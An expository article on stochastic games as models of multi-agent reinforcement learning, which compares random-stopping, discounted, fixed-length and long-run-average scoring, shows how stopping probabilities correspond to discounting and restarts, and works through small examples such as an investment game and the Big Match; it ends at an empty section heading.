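# Random-stopping and never-ending stochastic games as models of repeated multi-agent learning

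## Writing down the game: states, policies and ways of scoring play

A stochastic game is a mathematical model of repeated interaction in which the players' actions affect the situation they face. At each step the game is in some state, every player chooses an action, and the state and actions determine the payoffs and the probability of each next state. Shapley (1953) introduced the model in *Stochastic Games*, and Solan and Vieille (2015), in *Stochastic games*, describe it as the first general dynamic model of a game. Machine learning researchers often call it a Markov game and use it as the standard setting for multi-agent reinforcement learning, in which several learners improve by trial and error at the same time. The model becomes a Markov decision process, the usual model of one learner in a changing environment, when there is only one player, and an ordinary game played repeatedly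 when there is only one state.

In Shapley's stochastic games, every step has a positive chance of ending play, whatever the players choose. Play therefore ends with probability 1 and every player's expected payoff is finite, as the entry *Stochastic game* in the Encyclopedia of Mathematics notes. Gillette removed the stop in 1957, and Hoffman and Karp's *On Nonterminating Stochastic Games* (1966) gave a convergent algorithm for solving games that never end. The same distinction appears in work on learning. *On the Convergence of Policy Gradient Methods to Nash Equilibria* (Giannou, Lotidis and colleagues, 2022) studies players who repeatedly make small changes to their behaviour in whatever direction raises their own payoff. It places them in random-stopping games, where every step has a positive stopping probability and the score is the total payoff until play ends, and contrasts these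 with ergodic games, which never end. In an ergodic game, any fixed way of playing leads to the same long-run distribution of states wherever play began.

### The rules, and a small example

A stochastic game has a finite set of players $i = 1, \dots, N$, a finite set of states, and a finite set of actions for each player. At each step, the players take actions $a = (a_1, \dots, a_N)$ in the current state $s$. Each player $i$ then receives a payoff $r_i(s,a)$, and the game moves to state $s'$ with probability $P(s' \mid s,a)$. In a learning problem, the players typically know neither $r_i$ nor $P$ and have to learn about them by playing.

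D'Andrea and Light (2026), in *Equilibrium in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, give an example small enough to work out by hand. Two players play a game with states 0 and 1, and each chooses action 0 or action 1, where 1 means "invest". At every step, player $i$ receives $r_i(s,a) = s - a_i/2$. From state 0, the game moves to state 1 with probability $(a_1+a_2)/3$, which grows with the number of investors. From state 1, it stays in state 1 with probability $3/4$, whatever the players do.

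Each player receives a reward of 1 per step in state 1 and 0 in state 0, and investing reduces a player's reward by 1/2 in either state. From state 0, the game moves to state 1 with probability 1/3 if one player invests, 2/3 if two invest, and 0 if nobody does. From state 1, the game stays there with probability 3/4 and otherwise returns to state 0.

Nobody invests in state 1, because investing there lowers the immediate payoff by half a unit and leaves the chance of staying unchanged at 3/4. This assumes that the other player responds only to the state. If the opponent remembered and rewarded past investment, investing could be worthwhile despite the immediate loss.

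The players have a decision to make only in state 0. Only the investor bears the cost of investing, but both players benefit if the game reaches state 1. Whether investing is worthwhile therefore depends on what the other player does and how much future payoffs count.

### Policies, from full memory to none

A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and policies differ in what they may depend on. The most general kind uses the whole history $h_t = (s_0, a_0, s_1, a_1, \dots, s_t)$:

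- A history-dependent policy gives action probabilities $\pi_i(a_i \mid h_t)$. In the investment game: "in state 0, invest if the other player invested the last time we were here."
- A nonstationary Markov policy gives $\pi_{i,t}(a_i \mid s_t)$, which depends on the current state and the number of the step. For example: "invest in state 0 during the first ten steps, and never after."
- A stationary policy gives $\pi_i(a_i \mid s_t)$, which depends on the current state alone. For example: "in state 0, invest with probability 0.3."

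A stationary policy is a short list of numbers that gives one probability distribution over actions for each state. In the investment game, each player's policy takes two numbers, or one once state 1 no longer matters. This simplicity is much of the appeal of stationary policies for learning theory. In *A Payoff-Based Policy Gradient Method in Stochastic Games with Long-Run Average Payoffs*, Zhang and Mu (2024) restrict players to stationary policies, treat the set of these policies as a region of Euclidean space, and follow gradients within it.

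A policy profile $\pi = (\pi_1, \dots, \pi_N)$ assigns one policy to each player, and the players randomise independently of one another. The symbol $\pi_{-i}$ stands for the policies of everyone except player $i$.

### Four scores

The value of a policy profile to player $i$, written $V_i(\pi; s)$, is the player's expected score when play starts in state $s$ and everyone follows $\pi$. If the starting state is drawn from a distribution $\rho$, the value is the average of $V_i(\pi; s)$ over $\rho$. Zhang and Mu list four classic scores.

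| Score | Value $V_i(\pi; s)$ | How much step $t$ counts |
|---|---|---|
| Total over a fixed number of steps | $\mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_{t=0}^{H-1} r_i(s_t,a_t)\right]$ | Fully before step $H$, then not at all |
| Total until a random stop | $\mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T} r_i(s_t,a_t)\right]$, with $T$ the random last step | Fully, if play gets that far |
| Discounted total | $\mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t r_i(s_t,a_t)\right]$, with $0 \le \gamma < 1$ | By the factor $\gamma^t$ |
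| Long-run average | $\mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\lim_{n\to\infty} \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=0}^{n-1} r_i(s_t,a_t)\right]$ | As much as any other step, so no single step matters |

If no payoff exceeds $M$ in size and the stopping probability is never below $\zeta$, play reaches step $t$ with probability at most $(1-\zeta)^t$. The lecture notes *Shapley's Stochastic Games* sum the series $M + (1-\zeta)M + (1-\zeta)^2M + \dots$ to bound the size of the random-stop total by $M/\zeta$, so the total is finite. When the stopping probability is always $\zeta$, the random-stop total equals the discounted total with $\gamma = 1-\zeta$.

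Sorin's *Classification and Basic Tools* treats the scores as weighted sums of payoffs. Any set of weights on the steps that adds up to one defines a game. Equal weights on the first $H$ steps give the fixed-length score, up to scale, and geometrically shrinking weights give the discounted score. Very long games are the limit as the weight on any finite stretch of play goes to zero.

Theorems are harder to compare when they scale the discounted total differently. Daskalakis, Golowich and Zhang (2022), in *The Complexity of Markov Equilibrium in Stochastic Games*, multiply it by $1-\gamma$, which brings it back to the range of a single payoff. Zhang (2026), in *Fast Last-Iterate Convergence in Zero-Sum Markov Games with Bandit Feedback*, does not rescale it. With $\gamma = 0.99$, an error of 0.01 under the first convention is equivalent to an error of 1 under the second.

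The long-run average has a difficulty of its own, since the limit need not exist, and where it does exist it may depend on the starting state. Zhang and Mu deal with both by assumption: under every stationary profile the states settle into a single long-run distribution $p_\pi$, at a speed with a uniform bound. The value then becomes

$$V_i(\pi) = \sum_s p_\pi(s) \sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\, r_i(s,a),$$

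the average payoff in each state weighted by how often play visits it. The starting state has dropped out.

### How much memory a good policy needs

The choice of score affects what information an optimal policy needs to use. With a fixed number of steps, players need to consider how many remain. At the last step of the investment game, investing is pointless even in state 0, because the game ends before anyone can benefit from state 1, even if investing made sense earlier. Renault (2019), in *A tutorial on Zero-sum Stochastic Games*, gives the general results for two-player zero-sum games, where one player's gain is the other's loss. In the fixed-length game, some optimal policies depend only on the state and the step number. In the discounted game, optimal policies can be stationary, because the game ahead from a given state is the same at step 5 as at step 500.

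When play is scored by its long-run average, a policy may need to use more than the current state and the step number. An example is the Big Match, which Gillette introduced in 1957. At each step player 1 either waits or commits, and player 2 goes left or right. While player 1 waits, player 1 earns 1 on each step where player 2 goes right and 0 otherwise. Once player 1 commits, the payoff stays the same from that step on, at 1 if player 2 went left on that step and 0 if player 2 went right. The game is worth 1/2 per step to player 1 when played for any fixed number of steps or with any discounting.

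When the same game is scored by its long-run average, player 2 can hold player 1 to 0 if player 1 uses a stationary policy. If that policy commits with any positive probability, player 2 can go right every time, and the payoff eventually freezes at 0. If it never commits, player 2 can go left every time, and player 1 again gets 0. Renault notes that knowing the step number does not help. But Blackwell and Ferguson found in 1968 that player 1 can use memory to get as close to 1/2 as desired, by counting player 2's past lefts and rights and committing more readily after many lefts.

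This is a good reason to distrust a theorem about long-run averages that mentions only stationary policies until one has checked its assumptions. Such a theorem usually holds because it assumes ergodicity. That assumption rules out the Big Match, whose frozen payoffs depend on what happened on one particular step. According to the Encyclopedia of Mathematics, zero-sum games with the ergodic property do have stationary optimal policies.

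### Equilibrium, and the distance from it

A Nash equilibrium is a policy profile $\pi^*$ from which no player gains by changing policy alone:

$$V_i(\pi_i^*, \pi_{-i}^*) \ge V_i(\pi_i, \pi_{-i}^*) \quad \text{for every player } i \text{ and every policy } \pi_i.$$

If the inequality can fail by at most $\varepsilon$, the profile is an $\varepsilon$-Nash equilibrium. To test a stationary profile in a discounted game, it is enough to check stationary deviations. Daskalakis and colleagues point out that when the other players' policies depend only on the state, the remaining player faces a Markov decision process, where some deterministic stationary policy is a best response even among history-dependent policies.

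The definition used by Giannou and colleagues requires the inequality to hold on average over a given starting distribution, whereas Zhang's requires it to hold from every starting state. Zhang's condition is stronger, because a profile can satisfy the other one while prescribing bad actions in a state that play rarely reaches. Every discounted game has a stationary equilibrium that satisfies the stronger condition.

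A coarse correlated equilibrium relaxes the requirement that players randomise independently. Its object is a joint policy $\sigma$, which draws all the players' actions together. In the investment game, a coin toss at each visit to state 0 could decide which of the two players invests. No pair of independent policies reproduces this, since two players tossing their own coins would sometimes both invest and sometimes both hold back. The joint policy is a coarse correlated equilibrium if

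$$V_i(\sigma) \ge \max_{\pi_i} V_i(\pi_i, \sigma_{-i}) \quad \text{for every player } i.$$

The deviating player commits to $\pi_i$ beforehand, without seeing the common draw, while the others keep following their part of $\sigma$. Every Nash equilibrium satisfies the condition. To play a correlated equilibrium, the players need a shared source of randomness. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) notes this requirement for both the history-dependent and the nonstationary Markov versions.

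Coarse correlated equilibria are easy to compute in one-shot games, so they are often used when Nash equilibria are too hard to compute. But in stochastic games, Daskalakis and colleagues proved that finding even an approximate stationary coarse correlated equilibrium is PPAD-hard, meaning as hard as a class of equilibrium problems for which nobody knows an efficient method. This holds even with two players who take turns. The proof is unconditional when the equilibrium must hold from every state, but relies on a conjecture when it need only hold on average over starting states. If policies may depend on the step number, an efficient learning algorithm exists.

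Two-player zero-sum games allow a single number for the distance from equilibrium. Let $x$ and $y$ be the two players' policies and $V$ the value to player 1, which player 2 wants to make small. The duality gap, in Zhang's form, is

$$\mathrm{Gap}(x,y) = \max_s \left\{ \max_{x'} V(x',y;s) - \min_{y'} V(x,y';s) \right\}.$$

Adding and subtracting $V(x,y;s)$ inside the braces splits the expression into two terms. The first, $\max_{x'} V(x',y;s) - V(x,y;s)$, is what player 1 could gain by deviating, and the second, $V(x,y;s) - \min_{y'} V(x,y';s)$, is what player 2 could gain. Neither can be negative, so the gap is zero exactly at a Nash equilibrium. The investment game is not zero-sum, because both players like state 1, so the natural measure there is the largest gain any one player could get by deviating.

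### Score, data and convergence are separate choices

A learning problem must specify three things: how to score play, how the data arrive, and what converges. The data may come as episodes, each a fresh play from a new starting state, or as one unbroken run without resets. People often use "episodic" or "ergodic" as if either word settled all three choices, and even a careful paper can use one word for two of them. Giannou and colleagues use "ergodic" both for games with an infinite horizon and for convergence rates of time averages of past policies.

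The discounted score can be learned from episodes or from a single run. Daskalakis and colleagues use episodes, cutting each one off after $\log(1/\varepsilon)/(1-\gamma)$ steps because later steps contribute almost nothing to the score. For $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, that is about 460 steps. D'Andrea and Light learn it both from episodes of random length and along a single run. Zhang also uses a single run.

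It may seem odd that anyone can learn a sum that starts at step 0 from a run that starts only once. The discounted value satisfies

$$V_i(\pi; s) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\, r_i(s,a) + \gamma V_i(\pi; s') \,\right],$$

with $s'$ the next state. Each step of play supplies one payoff and one next state, hence one noisy sample of the bracket, which the learner can use to correct its estimate for $s$. Every visit to a state serves as a new start. The discount factor enters only the learner's arithmetic, and the game itself never has to stop.

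But the run has to keep visiting the states. If neither player in the investment game invests in state 0, an unbroken run that reaches state 0 stays there and yields no more information about state 1. Starting some episodes in state 1 avoids this. Zhang's theorem excludes such traps by assuming a bound on the expected time to get from any state to any other under every pair of stationary policies.

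Results also differ in what converges. Jin, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *V-Learning*, use episodes of fixed length, and their guarantee applies to a mixture of the policies played during learning. Giannou and colleagues also use episodes, but prove that the policies actually in use converge from starting points near certain equilibria. D'Andrea and Light's result concerns the long-run frequencies with which states and policies occur together. It covers both of their ways of gathering data and does not require the policies to converge. Zhang proves convergence of the policies in use for a discounted zero-sum game on a single run. Zhang and Mu prove it for the long-run average, under stability conditions on the game's equilibria.

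## Producing episodes from a chance of stopping

A chance of stopping after each step is enough to turn a stochastic game into a series of episodes. Each episode starts in a state drawn from $\rho$. The players take one step and collect their payoffs, and the episode then ends with probability $\zeta$. If it continues, the next state is drawn from $P(\cdot \mid s,a)$ and the players take another step. Otherwise, a new episode begins. In this section, $P$ gives the probability of each next state if play continues, so these probabilities sum to one. Giannou and colleagues combine the stopping and next-state draws, so their transition probabilities sum to $1-\zeta$, and the remaining $\zeta$ is the probability of stopping.

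### How long an episode lasts

Number the steps from 0 and let $T$ be the last one. With a constant $\zeta$, play reaches step $k$ only by surviving $k$ tosses, which happens with probability

$$\Pr(T \ge k) = (1-\zeta)^k.$$

The number of steps in the episode, $L = T+1$, therefore has a geometric distribution, $\Pr(L=n) = \zeta(1-\zeta)^{n-1}$. Adding up the chances of reaching each step gives its mean:

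$$\mathbb{E}[L] = \sum_{k=0}^{\infty} (1-\zeta)^k = \frac{1}{\zeta}.$$

The mean is a poor predictor of any single episode's length. With $\zeta = 0.01$, episodes last 100 steps on average, but half end within 69 steps and about one in twenty lasts more than 300. The most likely length is one step. The standard deviation is $\sqrt{1-\zeta}/\zeta$, which is 99.5 here, almost as large as the mean.

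An episode that has lasted 500 steps has the same expected number of steps remaining as a new one, $1/\zeta$. A good policy can therefore ignore the step number, as in the discounted game.

### Why stopping amounts to discounting

Take any policy profile, including one that uses the whole history. Imagine that the players carry on after the stop, without being paid, so that a payoff $r_t$ exists for every $t$. The coin tosses are independent of these payoffs. Then

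$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T} r_t\right] = \sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \mathbb{E}\big[\mathbf{1}\{T \ge t\}\, r_t\big] = \sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \Pr(T \ge t)\, \mathbb{E}[r_t] = \sum_{t=0}^{\infty} (1-\zeta)^t\, \mathbb{E}[r_t].$$

The right-hand side is the discounted total with $\gamma = 1-\zeta$. Exchanging the sum and the expectation is valid because the size of the total is bounded by $M/\zeta$. The middle equality uses independence.

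The imagined continuation changes nothing for the players. A player who is still choosing actions knows that play has not ended, but with a constant $\zeta$ they can infer nothing from this about the states or the other players. So both games have the same policies, and each policy profile gives every player the same expected score in both. The games therefore have the same equilibria and, for each $\varepsilon$, the same $\varepsilon$-equilibria.

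*Constant payoff in zero-sum stochastic games* (Oliu-Barton and Ziliotto, 2018) lists three interpretations of a discount factor: the game may stop, the players are impatient, or later steps have smaller weights. The three are equivalent in expectation.

There is also a version in which only the last step pays. The expected payoff at step $T$ is

$$\mathbb{E}[r_T] = \sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \zeta (1-\zeta)^t\, \mathbb{E}[r_t],$$

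which is $\zeta$ times the discounted total. Gimbert and Zielonka (2010), in *Blackwell-Optimal Strategies in Priority Mean-Payoff Games*, attribute this reading to Shapley: nature may stop the game in any state, and the state where it stops determines the one payment. A learner could thus estimate a policy's value from final payoffs alone, dividing their average by $\zeta$, although that would throw away most of the data.

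### When the chance of stopping depends on play

In many problems the players influence when an episode ends. For example, a robot that falls over ends its trial. Giannou and colleagues allow for this with a stopping probability $\zeta(s,a) > 0$ that varies with the state and the actions, and write $\zeta$ for its minimum. The short proof above no longer works, because the chance of still being in play at step $t$ depends on the players' earlier actions.

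The repair is to let the discount factor carry the part of the stopping probability that every state and action share, and to model the surplus as a move to a dead state. Set $\gamma = 1-\zeta$ and add a state $\dagger$, which pays nothing and which play never leaves. The transition probabilities of the new game are

$$P'(s' \mid s,a) = \frac{1-\zeta(s,a)}{\gamma}\, P(s' \mid s,a), \qquad P'(\dagger \mid s,a) = \frac{\zeta(s,a)-\zeta}{\gamma}.$$

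These probabilities sum to one, and none is negative because $\zeta$ is the minimum. In the original game, a move from $s$ to $s'$ has probability $(1-\zeta(s,a))P(s' \mid s,a)$, which equals its discounted weight $\gamma P'(s' \mid s,a)$ in the new game. Every path through the ordinary states therefore has the same weight in both games, and $\dagger$ adds nothing to the values, so the values agree for every player and every profile.

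A game with one player, one state and two actions is enough to check this. Action A pays 1 and stops play with probability 0.5. Action B pays 0.9 and stops play with probability 0.1. A player who always takes A collects $1/0.5 = 2$ on average before the end, and one who always takes B collects $0.9/0.1 = 9$. Here $\zeta = 0.1$ and $\gamma = 0.9$. Action B never leads to $\dagger$, while A leads there with probability $0.4/0.9 = 4/9$. The discounted value of always taking A satisfies

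$$V_A = 1 + 0.9 \cdot \tfrac{5}{9}\, V_A,$$

so $V_A = 2$, as it should be.

The choice of $\gamma$ is partly a matter of convention. It can take any value from $1-\zeta$ to 1, provided the chance of moving to $\dagger$ is set to $1-(1-\zeta(s,a))/\gamma$. At $\gamma = 1$ there is no discounting, and every stop is a move to $\dagger$. The lecture notes *Shapley's Stochastic Games* set up the model this way, with a terminal state that absorbs play. The smallest permitted value is usually the best choice, because error bounds for discounted games tend to grow with $1/(1-\gamma)$.

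This construction loses ergodicity. In the A/B game, a player who always takes B stays forever in the starting state, whether that is the ordinary state or $\dagger$, so the long-run distribution depends on the start. In other games, every profile runs some surplus risk wherever it goes, so play always ends up in $\dagger$ and everyone's long-run average payoff is 0 whatever they do. The long-run distribution is then unique, but it is useless because it puts all its weight on $\dagger$. A learning theorem that needs play to keep returning to the ordinary states does not apply to either kind of game.

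Gimbert and Zielonka use absorbing states differently. Their discount factor depends on the state, and they give every state $s$ its own absorbing copy $s^*$, which pays $r(s)$ on every step. Stopping in $s$ becomes moving to $s^*$. The long-run average payoff is then $r(s)$ for the state $s$ where play stopped, so a discounted game turns into a long-run average game with the same expected payoff, provided the discounted total is scaled so that its weights sum to one. This game is not ergodic either, because the state where play stops depends on chance and on the starting state, much as in the Big Match.

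### Restarting instead of ending

An ergodic game results if play goes back to a fresh start whenever it would have stopped. With constant $\zeta$, the restarted game has transition probabilities

$$P_\rho(s' \mid s,a) = (1-\zeta)P(s' \mid s,a) + \zeta \rho(s').$$

The never-ending game is scored by its long-run average payoff. Joining the episodes of the stopping game end to end gives exactly the same sequence of states as the never-ending game.

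Fix a stationary profile $\pi$ and let $P_\pi$ be the matrix of transition probabilities between states when everyone follows it. A long-run distribution $d$, written as a row vector, has to reproduce itself after one step:

$$d = \gamma\, d P_\pi + (1-\gamma)\rho.$$

Since $\gamma < 1$, this has exactly one solution,

$$d = (1-\gamma)\,\rho\,(I-\gamma P_\pi)^{-1} = (1-\gamma)\sum_{k=0}^{\infty} \gamma^k \rho P_\pi^k.$$

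D'Andrea and Light derive the same formula by dividing the expected number of visits to each state during an episode by the episode's expected length. The formula holds for every stationary profile, so the restarted game is ergodic even if the original is not.

The state distribution also settles quickly. If two runs start in different states but share the same coin tosses and restart draws, they coincide from the first restart onwards, so after $t$ steps their state distributions differ by at most $\gamma^t$, whatever the policies. Restarts therefore guarantee a uniform speed of convergence, which Zhang and Mu have to assume for their long-run average games.

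If $r_{i,\pi}(s)$ is player $i$'s expected payoff in state $s$ under the profile, the average payoff in the restarted game is

$$\sum_s d(s)\, r_{i,\pi}(s) = (1-\gamma)\sum_{k=0}^{\infty}\gamma^k \rho P_\pi^k r_{i,\pi} = \zeta\, V_i(\pi;\rho).$$

All values shrink by the same factor $\zeta$, so a deviation that gains $\varepsilon$ per episode gains $\zeta\varepsilon$ per step, and a stationary profile is an equilibrium of one game exactly when it is an equilibrium of the other. Equilibrium here means that no player can gain by deviating, on average over $\rho$. If $\rho$ gives every state positive probability, an exact equilibrium is also an equilibrium from every starting state.

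### Restarts when the players control the stopping

With a stopping probability that depends on play, the restarted game is still ergodic, because every step has at least a chance $\zeta$ of a fresh start. Its average payoff, however, is no longer a fixed multiple of the value. Over a long run with $n$ restarts, a player collects about $nV_i(\pi;\rho)$ in about $n\,\mathbb{E}_\pi[L]$ steps, so the average payoff per step is

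$$\frac{V_i(\pi;\rho)}{\mathbb{E}_\pi[L]}.$$

Probability theorists call this the renewal-reward identity. *Steady State Analysis of Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (2020) derives it for a single learner by averaging the Bellman equation over the long-run distribution, and the argument carries over here. In the stopping game, the value of the current state is

$$V(s) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\big[r(s,a) + (1-\zeta(s,a))\,V(s')\big].$$

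Once the restarted run has settled, the value of the state it is in has the same mean at one step as at the next. The next state is $s'$ with probability $1-\zeta(s,a)$ and otherwise a fresh start, worth $V(\rho)$ on average. Writing $\mathbb{E}_d$ for the mean over the settled run,

$$\mathbb{E}_d[V(s)] = \mathbb{E}_d\big[(1-\zeta(s,a))V(s') + \zeta(s,a)V(\rho)\big].$$

Setting the two expressions for $\mathbb{E}_d[V(s)]$ equal leaves

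$$\mathbb{E}_d[r(s,a)] = V(\rho)\; \mathbb{E}_d[\zeta(s,a)].$$

The last factor is the share of steps that end an episode, which is one over the mean episode length. With a constant $\zeta$, this share is the same for every policy. Otherwise, the policy affects both the total reward per episode and the episode length, so the average reward per step can rise while the total falls.

This happens in the A/B game. Always taking A gives an average of $2/2 = 1$, and always taking B gives $9/10 = 0.9$. A player scored by the total should take B, but should take A in the restarted game.

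| | Always A | Always B |
|---|---|---|
| Mean steps per episode | 2 | 10 |
| Expected total per episode | 2 | 9 |
| Average per step, restarting at once | 1 | 0.9 |
| Average per step, waiting in $\dagger$ before a restart | 0.2 | 0.9 |

The reversal happens because the player loses less from a stop when the game restarts. A stop in the stopping game takes away everything that would have come later, whereas a stop in the restarted game only returns the player to $\rho$. In the A/B game, the player loses nothing by returning there. Training a walking robot with immediate restarts, and scoring it by average payoff per step, therefore removes much of the penalty for falling over.

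The last row of the table combines the two constructions. It uses $\gamma = 1-\zeta$ and the dead state $\dagger$ as before, but restarts play with constant probability $\zeta$ on every step, including steps spent in $\dagger$. A player whose episode ends early waits in $\dagger$ with zero payoff until the next restart. Cycles last $1/\zeta$ steps on average under every policy, so the average payoff is again $\zeta V_i(\pi;\rho)$, and the game is ergodic because restarts take play out of $\dagger$. The drawback is time spent waiting in $\dagger$, which takes up four steps in five for a player who always takes A.

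The key condition is that the policy cannot change the mean episode length, and fixed-length episodes also meet it. *Optimistic Q-learning for average reward and episodic reinforcement learning* (2024) turns a single learner's episodes of exactly $H$ steps into one long-run average problem, in which the best average payoff is the best episode total divided by $H$. The best action depends on the step number, so the state has to include it, which increases the number of states from $S$ to $HS$.

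### Visit frequencies in the investment game

In the investment game, let $\gamma = 0.8$, so that episodes last five steps on average. Suppose each player invests half the time in state 0 and never in state 1. The number of investors in state 0 is then one on average, and the chance of moving from state 0 to state 1 is $1/3$. From state 1 the game stays put with probability $3/4$. Let $d_1$ be the share of steps in state 1 and $\rho_1$ the chance that an episode starts there. The equation for the long-run distribution gives

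$$d_1 = 0.8\left[\tfrac{1}{3}(1-d_1) + \tfrac{3}{4}d_1\right] + 0.2\,\rho_1,$$

and hence $d_1 = 0.4 + 0.3\rho_1$.

If the original game runs forever without restarts, moves into state 1 must balance moves out of it, so $\tfrac13(1-d_1) = \tfrac14 d_1$ and $d_1 = 4/7$. Each player's expected payoff is 1 in state 1 and $-1/4$ in state 0, where a player loses $1/2$ half the time. The rest of the table follows from these numbers.

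| How play runs | Share of steps in state 1 | Average payoff per step | Expected total per episode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Episodes starting in state 0 | 0.4 | 0.25 | 1.25 |
| Episodes starting in state 1 | 0.7 | 0.625 | 3.125 |
| One endless run, no restarts | 4/7 ≈ 0.571 | 13/28 ≈ 0.464 | – |

In both episodic rows, the average payoff is one fifth of the total, as the restart formula requires.

The same policies spend 40%, 57% or 70% of their time in the good state, depending on how play begins and whether it restarts. With $\zeta = 0.2$, one step in five is the first of its episode, so the starting state has a large effect. At $\gamma = 0.99$ the two episodic shares are 0.562 and 0.579, close to $4/7$. They would equal $4/7$ exactly at any discount factor if episodes started in state 1 with probability $4/7$, because play would then begin in its long-run distribution.

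Visit frequencies determine how much data the learners get about each state and how much a mistake there matters. Policies trained in short episodes from state 0 and then used in an endless run will visit state 1 considerably more often than they did in training.

### What equal expected totals leave out

The three readings of a discount factor give the same expected payoffs, but the spread of the payoffs can differ. Oliu-Barton and Ziliotto call the readings "equivalent for all purposes", which is right for their purposes because their theorem concerns expected payoffs. Suppose every step gives a payoff of 1. With $\gamma = 0.8$, the discounted total is always exactly 5. With $\zeta = 0.2$, the total until the stop is the length of the episode, which also averages 5 but has a standard deviation of about 4.5, and one episode in five has a total of only 1.

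Players who care about risk can therefore behave differently in the two games. Take a player for whom each further unit of payoff is worth half as much as the one before, so that a total of $x$ has utility $1-2^{-x}$. Offer this player a choice between 3 units at step 0, with nothing afterwards, and 1 unit on every step. In the discounted game, the stream gives a total of 5 and a utility of $31/32$, against $7/8$ for the 3 units. In the stopping game, the expected utility of the stream is

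$$1 - \sum_{n=1}^{\infty} 0.2 \cdot 0.8^{\,n-1}\, 2^{-n} = \frac{5}{6},$$

which is less than $7/8$, and the player takes the 3 units. The equality of the two games is an equality of means, so it covers only players who maximise the expected total. For learners that do, the extra spread still adds noise when they estimate gradients from episodes.

Averaging over episodes also differs from averaging over steps. D'Andrea and Light note that a step drawn at random from all the steps played is more likely to come from a long episode. With $\zeta = 0.2$, the mean episode lasts five steps, but the episode containing a randomly drawn step lasts nine on average. In the investment game with every start in state 0, the share of all steps spent in state 1 is 0.4. Computing this share separately for each episode and then averaging over episodes gives about 0.28, because one-step episodes, which never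 leave state 0, make up 20% of the episodes but only 4% of the steps. Averaging per-step payoffs in the same way gives about 0.10, while the correct figure is 0.25.

Pooling also skews the data when policies affect episode length. After equal numbers of A and B episodes, the pooled data contain five B steps for every A step. With a constant chance of stopping, each policy contributes steps in proportion to the number of episodes that used it, apart from random variation.

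Memory across episodes also breaks the equivalence between the stopping game and the restarted game, which were compared only for stationary profiles. In a single stopping game, nothing can carry over from an earlier episode. In an endless string of episodes, players may remember what the others did before the last restart, and that can create new equilibria. For example, when $\zeta = 1$, every episode lasts one step. Let two players earn 3 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect, while a lone defector earns 4 and the other player 0. The only equilibrium of a single episode is for both to defect. Suppose instead that the players score the whole string by its long-run average, and that each cooperates until the other defects, then defects forever. A player who defects gains one unit in one episode but then averages at most 1 instead of 3, so cooperation is an equilibrium.

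Learners have a memory of earlier episodes, since their current policies depend on past results. The players that Giannou and colleagues study keep one policy for the whole episode, and none plays badly in one episode to influence what the others learn for the next. A more far-sighted player might do this, and the equilibria of a single episode would then not describe the result.

### Other kinds of uncertain length

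Geometric lengths are a special case. Neyman and Sorin (2009), in *Repeated games with public uncertain duration process*, study games in which the number of steps $L$ is random with a finite mean, may have any distribution, and is independent of what happens in play. The players may receive signals about $L$ as they go, and in the main model everyone receives the same signals. Without any signals, the expected total divided by the expected length is a weighted average of the payoffs, in which step $t$ has weight

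$$w_t = \frac{\Pr(L > t)}{\mathbb{E}[L]}.$$

Only a constant stopping probability makes these weights shrink at a constant rate, so no single discount factor reproduces any other distribution of lengths.

Suppose that the stopping probability is 0.5 in half of all episodes and 0.1 in the other half, and that nobody tells the players which kind they are in. At the start, the chance that the current step is the last is 0.3. After five steps, the players can be about 95% sure that they are in a long episode, and that chance has fallen to 0.12. The future matters more the longer the episode has lasted, so a policy that ignores the step number may no longer be good enough. Neyman and Sorin prove that in two-player zero-sum games with a publicly known state, each player has an optimal policy that depends only on the current state and what everyone knows about the remaining length. When lengths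 are geometric, that knowledge never changes, so the policy depends only on the state and is a stationary policy of the discounted game.

In very long games, the distribution of the length stops affecting the value per expected step. The uniform value of a zero-sum game that never ends is a number $v$ that each player can secure, up to any small $\varepsilon$, with a single policy that works for every sufficiently large number of steps. Mertens and Neyman proved in 1981 that finite stochastic games have a uniform value when the players observe the states and each other's actions. Neyman and Sorin show that, whenever the uniform value exists, the value per expected step of the game with uncertain length tends to $v$ as the expected length grows.

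The proof is short. Player 1 has a policy that secures an average of at least $v-\varepsilon$ in every game of $N$ steps or more. Episodes shorter than $N$ can cost at most a fixed amount, about $NM$ for payoffs no larger than $M$. The expected total is therefore at least

$$\mathbb{E}[L](v-\varepsilon) - NM,$$

and after division by $\mathbb{E}[L]$ the last term disappears as the expected length grows. The same argument works for player 2. It does not matter if most episodes are short, as long as the mean is large, because the long ones then contain nearly all the steps.

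The argument extends in part to games that have more players and are not zero-sum. If a profile is an $\varepsilon$-equilibrium per step for every sufficiently large fixed number of steps, it is nearly one for every uncertain length with a large enough mean. This implication holds in one direction only, and it does not guarantee that an equilibrium found in one kind of episode will remain an equilibrium in another.

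All of this assumes that the players cannot influence the length, so it does not cover the A/B game. What each player knows about the length can also matter. In a zero-sum game with a uniform value, it does not matter in the limit, because the policy in the proof ignores every signal about the length and works just as well if the opponent knows the exact number of steps. This argument may not apply to repeated games with incomplete information on both sides, where chance picks one of several payoff tables at the start and each player learns something different about which one it was. Such a game need not have a value when it is infinitely repeated, because the most that player 1 can guarantee (the maxmin) may be smaller than the least to which player 2 can hold player 1 (the minmax).

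Neyman and Sorin prove that if both players have the same information about the length $L$ of these games, the value per expected step converges to the limit for games of known length as the expected length grows, with an error of order $1/\sqrt{\mathbb{E}[L]}$. This holds even if the signals about the length depend on earlier actions, but it can fail if they depend on the payoff table, because a player who knows more about the table then also knows more about the length.

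*The Value of Two-Person Zero-Sum Repeated Games with Incomplete Information* (Neyman, 2012) shows that when the players have different information about the game's length, every number between the maxmin and the minmax of the infinitely repeated game is the value of some long finite game. So if each learner has private information about the payoffs, telling only one learner how many steps remain can move the value anywhere in that range. It should make little difference to the value of a long zero-sum game whose state both learners can see.

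## Choosing how likely play is to stop, and what that does to the equilibria

The stopping probability $\zeta$ determines how much future payoffs count, so changing it changes the game and may change its equilibria. If a designer raises $\zeta$ to get shorter episodes and more fresh starts, the players may therefore learn different behaviour instead of learning the same behaviour sooner.

### Thresholds in the investment game

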